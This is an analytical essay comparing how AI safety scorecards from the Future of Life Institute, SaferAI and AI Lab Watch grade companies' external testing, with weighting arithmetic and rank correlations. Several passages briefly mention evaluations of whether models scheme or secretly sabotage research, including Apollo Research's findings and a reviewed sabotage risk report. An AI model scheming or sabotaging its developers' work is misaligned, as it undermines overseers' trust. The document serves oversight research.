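The answer on this list that gives testers the most freedom adds little, because any customer can test a released model and publish the results. OpenAI did not choose the strictest option, which was to commit in advance to publishing an independent report without redactions.

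The external tests finished after many teams at OpenAI had begun using GPT-5.5 for normal work. If Apollo Research had found that the model sabotaged research, for example, OpenAI's researchers might already have relied on it for weeks. The Institute advised OpenAI to assess such risks before broad internal use. Meta reported that its external tests had finished before that stage.

The entry on external testing describes these arrangements but leaves out what the testers found. Some findings appear elsewhere in the sheet. Under scheming, for example, the Institute quotes Apollo Research, which found no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm than its comparison models. Reviewers have to read several rows to judge whether the outside testing was useful.

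The Institute called OpenAI's external testing "strong", and the company ranked first in Risk Assessment, but its grade was only a C+. On the scale, a C goes with "little external input", which is an odd description of work by seven outside testers. The panel's comments suggest that the grade was low because OpenAI ran no human trials for GPT-5.5 and reported no independent review of its tests, and because the Institute thought payment limited its testers' independence. The published grades do not show how much each of these counted.

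### How much external testing can change the total

If reviewers give all six Risk Assessment indicators equal weight, external testing makes up a sixth of the domain, which makes up a sixth of the overall score. External testing is then 1/36 of the overall score, or just under 3%. A company that went from an F (0) to an A (4.0) on external testing would gain 4.0/36, or about 0.11 points, overall. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in July 2026 was 0.38 points, more than three times as much.

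Equal weighting is an assumption. External testing would be worth nothing if all the domain's reviewers ignored it, and a sixth of the total if they considered nothing else, in which case the same improvement would add 0.67 points. The true value lies somewhere in between and may differ from one reviewer to the next.

The same assumption gives these values for the other domains:

| Domain | Indicators | Share of the total for each indicator | Gain from F to A on one indicator |
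|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | 1/36 | 0.11 |
| Current Harms | 9 | 1/54 | 0.07 |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | 1/24 | 0.17 |
| Existential Safety | 4 | 1/24 | 0.17 |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | 1/24 | 0.17 |
| Information Sharing | 10 | 1/60 | 0.07 |

An indicator counts for more if it shares its domain with fewer others. Three of the four Governance indicators concern whistleblowing, so whistleblowing is worth an eighth of the total. A company that went from F to A on all three would gain 0.5 points, four and a half times what it could gain from external testing. External testing, independent review and bug bounties together are worth only a twelfth of the total, or 0.33 points. The difference follows from how the Institute divided the indicators among domains, and nothing in its method suggests that it ranks whistleblowing above outside testing.

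Small gains can still change a company's overall grade. If the panel thought OpenAI deserved a B for external testing and the company improved to an A, it would gain 0.03 points on equal weights, enough to raise its overall score from 2.28 to 2.31 and its grade from C to C+. xAI scored 0.65 overall, just short of a D-. Improving from an F to a C on external testing would raise its score to about 0.71 and its grade to a D-.

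In practice, an improvement on one indicator might not change the domain grade. Reviewers give one letter for the whole domain, and adjacent letters are 0.3 or 0.4 points apart. Going from B to A on one of six indicators raises the domain average by only 0.17, so a reviewer could notice the improvement and still give the same letter. In another case, the same improvement might be just enough to raise the grade from C+ to B-.

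External testing can also affect the grade through other indicators. The entry on OpenAI's own dangerous-capability tests includes work by SecureBio and the two government bodies. Under elicitation, reviewers read that OpenAI gave outside researchers versions of the model that refuse less. In the Existential Safety domain, the indicator on support for outside safety researchers covers access to models. A company that gives outsiders access to its models may therefore gain somewhat more than 0.11 points, though nobody can calculate how much more from the published grades.

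### Changes since the first edition

The Future of Life Institute has kept the basic design of its Index since the first edition, in which seven reviewers graded six companies in six domains. The 2026 edition also has seven reviewers and six domains, but it covers nine companies.

By December 2025, the Institute was using 35 indicators, six of them in Risk Assessment. For July 2026, it kept all 35, including the three on outside checks, and added two to Current Harms, on safety incidents and military use. The additions reduced the weight of the other indicators in Current Harms. External testing still counts for 1/36 of the overall grade, because it is one of six indicators in Risk Assessment and each domain counts for a sixth.

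The evidence has changed more than the list of indicators. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) announced the December 2025 edition for the Institute and called the survey answers from five companies a win for transparency. Such answers matter a great deal for assessing external testing. Much of the detail about GPT-5.5, including how long the testers had and which ties OpenAI ruled out, comes from OpenAI's survey answers.

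For the July 2026 edition, the Institute added a question about testers' financial ties, so reviewers could see that OpenAI vouched for the financial independence of some testers but not others. It also gave reviewers summaries of American state laws, whereas the previous edition had covered the EU's Code.

Between December 2025 and July 2026, the Institute's advice to companies moved away from external testing. In December, its advice to xAI and Google DeepMind dealt directly with external testing. In July, it told Google DeepMind to set up an independent audit and Meta to create ways of auditing its safety framework. Its July advice to xAI concerned the company's own tests and safety staff, although xAI's system card still did not specify any external testing. A company using this advice to prepare for the next edition would have learned more about audits than about giving testers longer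 access.

The Risk Assessment grades of the leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, fell from B in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to C+ in the July 2026 edition. The new question about ties may have contributed, but Google DeepMind, which also pays its testers, stayed at C+. The models and one member of the panel had also changed, so the lower grades are not good evidence that either company's external testing got worse.

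## How SaferAI and AI Lab Watch score the use of outside evaluators

SaferAI and AI Lab Watch both mark each company on a list of practices, multiply each mark by a weight and add up the results. The weights are a matter of judgement, but readers can see them and, if they disagree, recalculate the scores with different weights. They can't do that with the AI Safety Index, because its reviewers weight the indicators privately.

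SaferAI grades companies on what they commit to in their safety frameworks, while Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch graded them on what they appeared to be doing, based on public information.

### How SaferAI turns a framework into a percentage

SaferAI explains its method most fully in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the study of twelve frameworks that it first published in December 2025 and has since revised. The study has 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

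- Risk identification is about how a company looks for dangers and works out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation is about how much risk the company will accept, and what measurements would show that it had reached the limit.
- Risk treatment is about safeguards, and tests of both the model and the safeguards.
- Risk governance is about who makes the decisions and who checks them.

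A company that only mentions a criterion scores 10% on it, and the higher scores are 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

SaferAI publishes a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 marks (65 criteria for twelve companies). A company can therefore see why it lost marks on, say, outside audits, and an outsider who thinks SaferAI misread a sentence can look it up.

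Vague wording lowers the mark, so "we may consider" scores less than "we will". In February 2025, for example, xAI committed to having an outside red team (people who try to make a model misbehave) test its safeguards, but in the August version of its framework, it wrote only that it "may" give such teams unredacted copies of its publications. SaferAI therefore lowered xAI's marks on three criteria about third parties.

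SaferAI bases its scores only on the companies' frameworks. It leaves out system cards and research papers because they may describe something a company did once and has no plans to repeat. It also thinks including them would favour large companies, which publish more, and that system cards vary too much in detail to compare. These are good reasons if the aim is to compare commitments. But leaving these documents out means a company gets no credit for external testing it has done unless it also promises such testing in its framework.

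A company without a framework gets no score, so SaferAI's study leaves out Mistral, which promised a framework at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

### What SaferAI asks about third parties

Ten of the 65 criteria concern outsiders. In the table, "share of total" is the most that a criterion can add to a company's overall score. The share for external auditors, for instance, is half of the audit group, which is a fifth of governance, which is a quarter of the total: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 2.5%. (The fifth is what remains after the weights of the other governance groups.)

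| Criterion | What a company has to commit to for full marks | Weight in its group | Share of total | Highest mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for unknown risks | Outsiders look for new dangers before release, and the company explains why their expertise, time, resources and access are adequate | 30% | 1.5% | 10% (Amazon) |
| Validation of risk models | Independent experts review the company's accounts of how harm could happen, and answer for their opinions | 20% | 2.0% | 50% (Anthropic, G42, xAI) |
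| Vetting of capability tests | Independent experts review how the company tests for dangerous abilities | 15% | 0.75% | 25% (G42, Magic) |
| Replication of capability tests | Outsiders repeat those tests, or run them instead of the company | 15% | 0.75% | 50% (Anthropic) |
| Vetting of safeguard tests | Independent experts review how the company checks that its safeguards work | 30% | 1.5% | 50% (OpenAI) |
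| Replication of safeguard tests | Outsiders repeat those checks, or run them instead of the company | 30% | 1.5% | 50% (Anthropic) |
| Non-interference with findings | Outside evaluators can write their reports independently | 15% | 0.19% | 0% |
| External auditors | Outsiders with enough access review risks, safeguards and whether the company follows its framework | 50% | 2.5% | 90% (G42) |
| Verification of security | Outsiders confirm that security is strong enough to protect the model | Alternative | Up to 4.4% | 25% (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
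| Verification of misuse safeguards | Outsiders confirm that safeguards against misuse are strong enough | Alternative | Up to 4.4% | 25% (OpenAI, G42) |

The two criteria marked "alternative" cover outside verification of security and of misuse safeguards. In each area, SaferAI compares the mark for outside verification with the mark for the company's own description and evidence, and uses the higher one. A company that wrote little about its security could still get full marks by committing to a rigorous outside check. So far the two criteria have not changed any company's score, because every company that got a mark for outside verification got a higher one for its own account.

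The other eight criteria are worth 10.7% of the total. SaferAI gives more weight to checks of a company's work than to tests by outsiders. Audits, validation of risk models and vetting of test methods make up 6.75% of the total, while the three criteria under which outsiders test the model or its safeguards make up 3.75%.

Of those three, only the search for unknown risks has to happen before release. The external testing that OpenAI arranged for GPT-5.5 mostly covered known dangers such as hacking and biology, so it fits better under replication of capability tests. A company that committed fully and firmly to such testing would gain at most 0.75 points out of 100 under that criterion.

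SaferAI sets no minimum for how much time or access outside evaluators get. When it grades a company's search for unknown risks, the company has to describe the time and access it will give and justify why they are adequate. A company that argues well for two weeks could therefore score higher than one that promises five weeks without explanation.

Without non-interference, a company can suppress an alarming result, but the criterion is worth less than a fifth of a point. All twelve companies score 0% on it, and improving that score would add little to their totals.

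SaferAI gives outside checks of risk models more weight because they matter more to its idea of good risk management. A risk model sets out how an AI system could cause harm, including who would misuse it, what help they would need from it and how likely they would be to succeed. When SaferAI introduced its ratings in 2024, it described a typical argument over whether a company's safeguards were adequate. One person worries about an attack that could kill more than a million people. Another puts the chance of it at about 5% and considers that acceptable. They disagree about how likely the harm is and how much risk is tolerable. More test results for the AI system would not settle either point, but an outside expert who reviewed the risk model could at least challenge the 5% estimate.

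### The sum for one company in July 2025

SaferAI used to split the search for unknown risks into more criteria. The Future of Life Institute's published score sheet for July 2025 uses SaferAI's criteria and has separate rows for outside evaluators' expertise, their access and non-interference with their findings. Its columns cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in that order.

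| Criterion under "third parties" | Weight | OpenAI | The other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate expertise to identify hazards | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Adequate resources, time and access to the model | 33% | 10% | 0% |
| Commitment to non-interference with findings | 34% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI's score for third parties was therefore:

(0.33 × 0%) + (0.33 × 10%) + (0.34 × 0%) = 3.3%

The sheet rounds this to 3%. "Third parties" made up 30% of the score for the search for unknown risks, which made up 20% of risk identification, which made up 25% of the total. OpenAI's bare mention of access was worth 3.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.25, or about 0.05 points out of 100. Full marks on all three lines would have earned it 1.5 points.

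The zeros mean that these companies had not committed in their frameworks to letting outsiders look for unknown risks. Outsiders may still have tested their models. Validation of risk models was scored separately and counted for 20% of its group's score. Meta got 50% for it, Anthropic 25%, OpenAI 10%, and Google DeepMind and xAI 0%.

By the time of the twelve-framework study, SaferAI had merged expertise and access into one criterion, put non-interference under the transparency of test results, and reduced the risk identification criteria from twelve to nine. These changes make it harder to track companies over time, which is the reason Stelling and colleagues give for keeping their method fixed. Meta's score for risk identification fell from 33% in the July 2025 sheet to 23% in the study. Stelling and colleagues list two companies that changed their frameworks during the analysis, and Meta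 is not one of them, so the drop probably comes from changes in the criteria or the marking.

### SaferAI's results since 2024

In October 2024, SaferAI rated companies from 0, for no risk management, to 5, for strong risk management. No company scored above 4, SaferAI's threshold for strong practices. The ratings covered three dimensions and left out governance because SaferAI worried about counting the same strengths twice. They were based on all of a company's public documents, including system cards and research.

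In July 2025, SaferAI switched to percentage scores, began grading governance and based its scores only on the companies' frameworks. Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22% and Google DeepMind 20%. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both scored higher in 2024. Campos said that Google DeepMind did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies.

MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) reported that Meta had risen from 14% to 22% and that companies were generally improving. But the two rounds used different documents and one had an extra dimension, so a company's score could change without any change in what it did. Semafor nevertheless described them as the same analysis. Meta's rise is easier to believe than most because it published its framework in February 2025, between the two rounds, giving SaferAI something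 to grade. The rise shows that Meta had written down more promises, but it isn't evidence that Meta was letting more outsiders test its models.

The study extended the ratings to twelve companies. The last column below adds up each company's points from the eight third-party criteria that have affected scores, using the detailed marks and weights that Stelling and colleagues published.

| Company | Overall score | Points from third-party criteria (maximum 10.7) |
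|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 4.5 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 3.8 |
| G42 | 25% | 4.0 |
| Meta | 22% | 0.8 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 0.6 |
| Microsoft | 19% | 0.5 |
| Amazon | 18% | 2.2 |
| xAI | 17% | 1.3 |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 0.0 |
| Magic | 11% | 0.4 |
| Naver | 10% | 0.3 |
| Cohere | 8% | 0.8 |

Stelling and colleagues report some of these figures inconsistently. Their main text gives several companies overall scores one percentage point lower, with Anthropic at 34% and Meta at 21%. It also gives OpenAI 50% for external audits, while the detailed results give 75%. With the lower mark, OpenAI would have 3.1 points from third parties.

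Even so, commitments to outside checks account for nearly 4 of the 15 points between Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind uses external evaluators, but it commits to almost no outside checks in its framework, so it could stop using these evaluators without breaking a promise or lowering its score by much.

About half of the points in the table come from audits. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, got 90% for committing to a yearly external audit of whether it follows its framework. SaferAI discloses that it helped write that framework. A company that takes advice from its grader has an advantage, though the mark may still be right, and anyone can check the published reasoning.

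Anthropic got 75% for a third-party review about once a year. Anthropic limits the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so an auditor could confirm that the company had run its biology tests on schedule without asking whether the tests were any good.

OpenAI's framework requires independent security audits for models that reach its "High" capability level, but gives no such detail for the more dangerous "Critical" level. OpenAI also commits to outside tests of its safeguards if it decides that such tests are necessary and that good ones are available.

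SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, but the marks in the table are older. Anthropic's marks, for example, apply to the May 2025 version of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### What AI Lab Watch measured

Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in 2024 with a list of things that companies should do and an assessment of how far they were doing them. He replaced that scorecard with a new one in May 2025. AI Lab Watch then scored seven companies in seven categories. These were the scores on 13 July 2025:

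| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Preventing risks from scheming | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
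| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| **Weighted score** | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** | **5%** | **3%** | **3%** | **1%** |

Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous capabilities and "uplift experiments", which measure how much a model helps people do something harmful. This category has the largest weight and contributes almost 12 of Anthropic's 27 points. OpenAI scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in this category but lower overall, mainly because Google DeepMind did more to boost safety research.

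The safety research category covers outside access to models. Stein-Perlman wanted companies to give external safety researchers deep access to their models, along with mentoring. Such researchers might study how a model works for months after its release, which can improve safety in the long run but comes too late to inform the decision to release it. A company could therefore do well in this category without letting outsiders test the model before release.

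Stein-Perlman gave a lot of weight to problems that companies had barely started on. Preventing scheming and preparing for extreme security together made up a third of the total, and no company scored above 8% in either, which is one reason his totals were so low. SaferAI, which gave credit for written commitments, ranked Meta just above Google DeepMind, whereas Stein-Perlman ranked Meta far below.

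In the discussion of *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site had so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute.

Another reader told Stein-Perlman that it was silly to give "a score based on guesswork" and asked what 37% was supposed to mean. SaferAI answers that question for its own scores, though imperfectly, by describing what earns each mark. AI Lab Watch's marks and weights were largely one person's judgement calls, as the site openly stated. They are good enough to show that Anthropic was well ahead of Meta on risk assessment, but too imprecise for OpenAI's three-point lead over Google DeepMind to mean much.

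### The 2024 complaint that companies hardly used outsiders

In May 2024, Stein-Perlman complained that AI companies were doing hardly any external testing and described in more detail what he wanted from it. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, when it was called ARC Evals, but as far as he could tell, it had received no special access since. Many people in AI safety nonetheless believed that it routinely tested new models before release.

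He knew of only one recent case of a company giving an evaluator early access. Google DeepMind had shared a model with the UK institute, and he considered that sharing minimal. The British government and the press had reported that companies had promised to let the institute test their models before release, but he suspected that no company had specifically promised this.

He had to correct the post soon afterwards because he had missed page 71 of Google DeepMind's technical report on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which described outside groups that had used the model for several weeks before release. The groups chose their own methods and could turn the safety filters down or off. Google DeepMind paid them, and some worked full-time while others worked one to three days a week. If someone who followed the companies this closely could miss the passage, other graders could too, so a company's score on external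 testing can depend on where it describes that testing.

Stein-Perlman did not count red-teaming by outside experts as external evaluation. In red-teaming, as he described it, a company might ask several biology experts to spend about ten hours each trying to get something dangerous out of the model. An external evaluator would instead bring a set of tests it had spent perhaps 10,000 hours developing. Both figures are rough, but the difference explains why he was unimpressed when companies listed outside experts who had tried a model.

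He asked for several things:

- Outsiders should test models for dangerous capabilities before release, with deeper access than customers get.
- For each safeguard, the company should either switch it off for the evaluator or argue explicitly that users could not get around it.
- Evaluators should ideally be able to publish their results, so that the public could hold the company to account.
- Some tests should take place during training and before the company uses the model internally, because someone could steal the model or the company could use it to develop more AI.

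He also considered whether an evaluator should be able to block a release. He thought companies were unlikely to agree to that for any meaningful test unless the law made them.

It was unclear why companies gave so little access. Anthropic had said that working with METR required significant science and engineering support. Someone who had apparently worked on the arrangement replied that the main trouble was keeping the model running while Anthropic rebuilt its systems, and that both organisations kept changing their contacts. He thought giving access was easy once the setup was in place. Another reader said someone at an AI company had told them that outside evaluators were slow and worse than the company at bringing out a model's abilities. Neither remark is strong evidence, but they point to different remedies. Better tools for sharing models would fix the engineering problem, but a company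 that thinks outsiders test poorly would have to want an independent opinion anyway.

The complaint is now out of date, at least for the leading companies. In the same discussion, someone from SecureBio wrote that it would like to test models for biological risks before release. Two years later, it tested GPT-5.5 before release. OpenAI also provided a version of the model without the usual safeguards, much as Stein-Perlman had asked. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it gave METR early access too.

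OpenAI only partly met his other requests because it kept the right to review pre-release findings and used the model internally before the outside tests finished.

### AI Safety Claims and the end of updates

By 2025, Stein-Perlman had turned to examining the conclusions companies drew from their own tests. In AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard*, he announced a companion site, AI Safety Claims, to analyse companies' tests for dangerous capabilities. As far as he knew, almost no one else was doing this analysis. He planned to extend it to safeguards because one company had said its model's safety depended on them.

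The site was a limited kind of independent review. Stein-Perlman could compare a company's published results with its conclusions and point out where the reasoning failed, but he could not inspect the transcripts or repeat a test because he worked only from published material.

On 9 June 2025, Stein-Perlman published *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. If he was right, more testing alone would not fix the problem, because a company that reports a high score on a biology test and then declares its model safe also has to explain why that score is compatible with safety.

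His argument also exposes a weakness in scoring by checklist. A company can earn marks for running tests and publishing the results even if the results do not support its decision to release the model. To notice this, someone has to read the report closely and know enough about biology or hacking to judge it, which is slow and has to be repeated for every new model.

Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch mostly by himself. He described the project in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* as "unincorporated, unfunded" and "just me", so no organisation was there to continue it when he stopped. Reletter's *AI Lab Watch* lists the blog's last posts, including one that called xAI's new safety framework "dreadful". The latest, from September 2025, was about how companies lobby on AI regulation. He stopped updating both sites that month.

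## Do the grades measure the quality of the testing?

When separate graders produce the same ranking, readers have some reason to trust it. In July 2025 all three scorecards covered Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, so readers can compare their rankings of those companies. A match wouldn't prove the rankings right, because graders who read the same documents can make the same mistakes.

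### How far the graders agree

Spearman's rank correlation is a common measure of how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and -1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
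| xAI | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The squares add up to 6. For n companies, the correlation is 1 - 6 × (sum of squares) / (n × (n² - 1)), so here it is:

1 - (6 × 6) / (5 × 24) = 0.7

This apparent agreement could be due to chance, because it covers only five companies. Of the 120 ways to order them, 14 match the Index at least this well, so a random ranking would do so about 12% of the time. The agreement also comes entirely from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both graders put at the top. Among the other three companies, the correlation is -0.5.

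AI Lab Watch's scores from the same month put Google DeepMind second and OpenAI third. Its scores correlate at 0.8 with the Index's and 0.7 with SaferAI's.

Small changes in rank can shift the correlation noticeably. The Future of Life Institute kept the five companies in the same order in December 2025, so the correlation with SaferAI's scores stayed at 0.7. By July 2026, Meta had overtaken xAI in the Index, and that one swap raises the correlation with the same SaferAI scores to 0.9.

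Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, studied six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance practices. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. More than half of the disagreement arose because agencies measured the same practice differently. For example, one agency might judge how a firm treats its workers by staff turnover, and another by the number of lawsuits. Most of the rest arose because agencies covered different practices, and very little because they weighted them differently.

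The AI graders seem to agree more than these agencies do, but five companies are too few to be sure. Some of the graders' agreement also comes from the Institute borrowing from both other graders. The domain based on SaferAI's criteria makes up a sixth of the Index, and the indicator that draws on AI Lab Watch's research record makes up about 1/24 if reviewers weight indicators equally.

The panel can borrow another group's evidence and still reach a different verdict. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a C for its safety framework and Meta a C-, whereas SaferAI had put Meta slightly ahead.

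### Tests a company runs and tests it promises

The graders agree much less about outside testing than about companies overall. In July 2026, the Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. SaferAI gave Anthropic the highest mark for commitments to third parties, followed by OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind.

The correlation between these two rankings is only 0.22 when the three companies with a C+ are each ranked second, the average of the first three ranks. The comparison is rough because the Institute's grade also covers companies' own tests and the two sets of marks come from different dates. But most of the disagreement comes from Google DeepMind, and the correlation without it is 0.74.

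Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, had tested Gemini 3.1 Pro for four kinds of danger: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The testers worked with the relevant filters off, and at least one had access for more than two weeks. But SaferAI gave Google DeepMind few points for outside checks, because the company had promised almost none of this in its framework.

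A company may have sensible reasons for testing without promising to. It can't be sure that evaluators will be available, as OpenAI found when METR lacked the capacity to test GPT-5.5 directly. A written promise also exposes a company to criticism if it later backs away, as Google DeepMind did from its promise to pause. The audits that Illinois will require give companies another reason to keep promises vague.

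SaferAI gave xAI more points than Google DeepMind for third-party commitments, but xAI did not specify any external testing in its system card for Grok 4.1.

The Index is therefore more useful for finding out whether outsiders tested the current model, while SaferAI's marks are better for judging whether the company has committed to outside testing in the future. Readers can't learn much from either grade about how good the testing was.

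### What companies leave blank

The Institute cannot make companies answer its survey, and it told them they could skip questions that were difficult or inconvenient. In 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind answered all seven questions about external testing, Meta answered three and Anthropic answered two. Z.ai replied that it had commissioned no external testing, so the other six questions did not apply.

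Anthropic named the UK AI Security Institute as a tester and described the arrangements for publishing findings. It left these questions blank:

- what ties it has to its evaluators
- how deep their access to the model was
- how long they had it
- how far it limited their use of the model
- whether it keeps their prompts and the model's answers.

The staff filled some gaps from Anthropic's system card, which describes how the UK institute tested pre-release versions of Claude Opus 4.7 for hacking and for signs of misalignment. In the misalignment tests, the institute could read all of the model's written reasoning. Where the staff found nothing, they often wrote "not specified".

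The table compares the evidence on external testing that the panel had for the four highest-ranked companies.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Muse Spark |
| Survey questions answered | 2 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Outside organisations named | 1 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Deepest access reported in the survey | Blank | Helpful-only or base model | Filters off | Helpful-only or base model |
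| Longest access | Blank | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | Blank |
| Pays testers | Blank | Offers to pay all of them | Yes | Blank |
| Publication of pre-release findings | By evaluators after company review, or in a company summary | Varies, including by evaluators after company review | Company summary only | Blank |
| External tests finished before broad internal use | Blank | No | Blank | Yes |
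| Risk Assessment grade | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |

The grades in the last row don't match the evidence above them. Meta named more testers than Anthropic and reported deep access and early testing, but its grade was a full letter lower. Judging by the panel's comments, the main reason was the companies' own tests. One reviewer praised Anthropic for testing whether its models scheme and whether they can do AI research alone, while the Institute noted that Meta had not tested for manipulation. These are good reasons for the grades, but they mean that a Risk Assessment grade doesn't show which company had the better outside testing.

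The Institute also criticised companies for what they had disclosed, writing that payment constrained the independence of testing at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It complained that other companies disclosed too little about governance ties and freedom to publish, but did not name them.

Something similar happened with timing. OpenAI admitted that its external tests finished late and was advised to assess those risks earlier. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not say when their tests finished, and neither received that advice.

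OpenAI still ranked first for risk assessment, so its openness may have helped it overall. But a company preparing for the next survey could reasonably decide that leaving a question blank is safer than giving an awkward answer.

The panel's sheet describes Meta's financial and governance independence from its testers as not specified, even though Meta had close ties to one of them. Scale AI, one of Meta's eight outside organisations, tested whether the model resisted harmful requests. In June 2025 Meta had bought a stake of about 49% in Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. These ties are much closer than a consulting fee, yet Meta listed Scale AI under a survey question about organisations with no financial or governance ties. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, by contrast, drew criticism for paying testers they do not appear to own.

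The Institute could tell reviewers to treat an unanswered question as if the company had given the least favourable answer. SaferAI already does something similar, since it gives 0% for anything a company leaves out of its framework. Such a rule would have given Anthropic a strong reason to answer the other five questions. But it would also lower the grade of a company that had arranged excellent testing but not described it, so the grade would depend even more on disclosure. A fairer option might be to publish two marks, one for the testing and one for how much the company disclosed about it.

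Even when a company answers a question, its answer can mislead. The survey asked whether each company had released the same version of its model that went through the final safety tests. Google DeepMind chose the answer that it had changed the model and described every change in its documentation. In the comment underneath, it said it had left "very minor fine-tuning changes" out of the summary for Gemini 3.1 Pro and considered an earlier report on Gemini 3 Pro sufficient. The staff copied the chosen answer into the grading sheet but left out the comment. The changes may well have been trivial, but the Institute could have caught this discrepancy without any power to inspect the company.

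The panel had almost no information about some companies. The entries for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral read "No public mention". In an AFP report published by NDTV, *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral said the Institute's framework did not suit its approach to developing models. Tegmark replied that the Institute had reached out "many, many times" without getting a response to the survey. His reply explains why the entry is empty but doesn't show that Mistral did no testing, though a company that has had several chances to describe its testing can hardly expect credit for it.

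### Did nobody review the companies' own tests?

METR had published two reviews in October 2025 that look much like what the Institute asks for, yet nine entries under independent review are marked "Not Mentioned."

In one review, METR examined Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which assessed whether the company's models might secretly undermine people's work. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but disputed parts of the argument. The other review concerned gpt-oss, a pair of OpenAI models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI had trained versions of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. METR reviewed the method and recommended changes, some of which OpenAI adopted.

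Only current flagship models count under Risk Assessment, and neither review covered one. Under a strict reading of that rule, the entries can be correct even though METR had reviewed both companies' work within the previous year.

But the staff applied the rule less strictly elsewhere. Under human trials, they recorded that Anthropic had run none for Claude Opus 4.7 and then described two it had run for Opus 4.6. They did the same for Google DeepMind, describing a laboratory trial that included Gemini 2.5 Pro. A reviewer reading the sheet would therefore learn about trials on earlier models, but not about METR's reviews.

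Meta's "Not Mentioned" entry for independent review may be wrong. Under external testing, Meta said that its work with Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design included "the interpretation and validation of evaluation results", which sounds like part of an independent review. But if these firms were advising Meta rather than checking its work, the entry is right. The sheet doesn't connect the two entries or give enough detail to tell.

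The verdicts were also worded more strongly than the evidence. "Not Mentioned" means the staff found no reference to a review, but one reviewer wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit", which is a claim about whether an audit took place. Elsewhere the Institute wrote that "almost no company" had secured genuinely independent review, although its sheet shows no exceptions.

The flagship rule gives companies little reason to pay for slow, careful reviews. If an outside review takes three months and the company releases a new flagship every two months, the Institute will be grading a different model by the time the reviewers finish, and the company will get no credit for the review under this indicator. The same problem affects METR's longer project with OpenAI.

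The rule is reasonable because a company shouldn't keep getting credit for one review of an old model. The staff could keep the rule and still record the latest review of any model, with its date and scope, as they did for human trials. Reviewers could then decide how much weight to give an older review.

### Mistakes in the July 2026 report

The July 2026 report contains several errors, including some about external testing. The most visible is OpenAI's overall grade, which is a C in the main table and the Institute's two-page summary but a C+ in the text under "Overall Rankings". Both grades appear with the same score, 2.28.

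The C follows the Institute's usual practice. Someone may instead have rounded 2.28 to the nearest letter grade, a C+. But that method would turn Anthropic's 2.66 into a B-, and the Institute gives Anthropic a C+ throughout.

The mistake about timing matters more. The Institute wrote that OpenAI was the only company to disclose whether its external tests came before or after broad internal use. Meta had also answered that question, saying the tests came first, and its answer appears in both the published survey and the panel's grading sheet. The summary therefore omits that Meta claimed to have done what the Institute was urging OpenAI to do.

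There are smaller slips too:

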